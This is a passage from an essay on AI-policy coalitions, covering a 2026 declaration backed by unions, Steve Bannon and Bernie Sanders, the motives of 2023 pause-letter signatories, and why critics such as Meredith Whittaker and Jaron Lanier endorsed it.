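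A broad coalition can also have more political influence. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and helped to draft the declaration, told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on legislators, but that they would be nervous if it joined forces with other unions, religious organisations and some allies on the right. Ben Cumming, the Institute's head of communications, also pointed to the coalition's breadth, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was "the only issue" on which Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

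There is good evidence that alliances across party lines work. A budget bill in July 2025 included a measure to keep states from regulating AI, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bannon, child-safety groups and dozens of state attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the measure. AI companies had wanted it, and a coalition only from the left would have had little chance of defeating it in a Republican Senate. But Trump later tried to block state regulation by executive order.

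The Take It Down Act of 2025, the law against publishing intimate images without consent, supports both sides. Republicans and Democrats passed it by a huge majority, so the coalition got the law it wanted. But Trump, who now oversees its enforcement, told a joint session of Congress while the bill was pending that he meant to use it himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

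The declaration's support is somewhat less broad than its list of organisations suggests. The list includes large unions and consumer groups such as Public Citizen, but also a travel website, a training centre for translators and a research network on extraterrestrial intelligence. Several names appear twice, and one entry is just "Self". Legislators will care about the teachers' union and ignore the length of the list. When Tegmark claimed at the Sanders event that 95 per cent of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, Hanna asked "what polling?" In the Future of Life Institute's own poll from that spring, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. That is still a large majority, and the 95 per cent figure may come from a differently worded question.

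### What signatories of the pause letter meant

People who sign a letter don't always share its publisher's beliefs, though the letter's critics tend to assume they do. In 2023, two MIT researchers interviewed or surveyed 37 experts who had signed the pause letter. Most agreed with its spirit, but many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. They all thought that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast.

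The critics who signed hoped the letter would influence three audiences. Some blamed competition rather than engineers for the pace of development, and wanted to give developers who wished to slow down an excuse to do so. Others wanted to hurry regulators. Still others hoped to correct the public's picture of AI as either an existential threat or a miraculous solution to everything. Bender makes nearly the same complaint about doomers and boosters, and it seems an odd reason to sign a letter that raises the possibility of nonhuman minds replacing us.

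Their worries overlapped with the scholars' in other ways. They feared that AI would produce convincing falsehoods, eliminate jobs, and give a small, homogeneous group of designers power over users around the world. Some also raised the abusive working conditions of people who label training data and the environmental harm of very large models, neither of which appears in the letter.

The 37 people in the study may not be typical of the more than 30,000 who signed. They also answered after the scholars' criticism was public, so some may have wanted to distance themselves from the Institute. Even so, their answers make it hard to treat the signatories as a bloc of longtermists.

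They also weaken the simple case for signing. If a signature endorses a text, these experts endorsed a pause that many of them did not want. They were expressing alarm about the speed of AI development, but readers of the list could not have known that. Academics who refused to sign and those who signed with private reservations may have held similar opinions about AI, but they differed in how they expected other people to use their names.

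### Critics who endorsed the declaration

Meredith Whittaker, one of the eleven scholars and still chief advisor to the AI Now Institute, is the most striking case. She harshly criticized Hinton's warnings in May 2023, but the declaration's page lists her as a signatory, with the title president of the Signal Foundation.

She has not attached an explanation to her signature, although the page has room for one and the Project Liberty Institute used it to record its reservations. The press reports that name her don't give her reasons either. In June 2023, before a digital rights conference in Costa Rica, she told Context that the industry risked having too much influence over AI rules, and that any meaningful regulation would depend on the people AI endangers most gaining power and making demands. She also put her hopes in privacy law and the organisation of workers. The declaration's list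 of unions and its principle on personal data relate to those hopes, but these sources don't show whether they persuaded her to sign.

It is also unclear whether she knew in advance that Bannon would endorse the text. But her name was still on the page on 12 May 2026, more than two months after newspapers reported his endorsement, so she evidently did not withdraw over it.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and author, also endorsed the declaration. In April 2023 he had argued in a *New Yorker* essay, "There Is No A.I.", that people should think of AI as a tool, not a creature. He and the DAIR authors had made similar points about language within a few weeks of each other. Three years later he could accept a text whose drafters wrote that AI should not claim experiences it lacks and that no AI system should become a legal person.

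### The price of a broad coalition

In 2023 the scholars had objected that a narrow group of technologists was speaking for everyone. The Future of Life Institute later kept out the industry and invited unions, churches, parents' groups and campaigners from both parties, though the scholars' objection may not have been the reason. It also had reason to broaden its appeal to the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below lost jobs and the effect on human relationships. But in America a coalition broad enough to frighten both parties has to include people like Bannon, and their inclusion raised a new objection.

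The breadth of the group probably affected the text as well. Allen was surprised at how quickly the people in New Orleans agreed, and even the least popular position in the declaration had 94 per cent approval. The declaration has no principle on racial discrimination, and one would have been unlikely to reach that level in a room that included *War Room*'s former correspondent. The meeting was private, so outsiders don't know whether anyone proposed one. If someone did, the participants whom some scholars object to were probably also responsible for the omissions that other scholars criticise.

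Organisers can avoid this by choosing their allies more carefully. A few weeks before the podcast, Maréchal had attended a press conference that Sanders held with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. She thought it was excellent, apart from some of his phrases about doom, and nobody there had to share a stage with Bannon. But Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress that spring, so Sanders and the unions could not have passed a federal law without Republican support.
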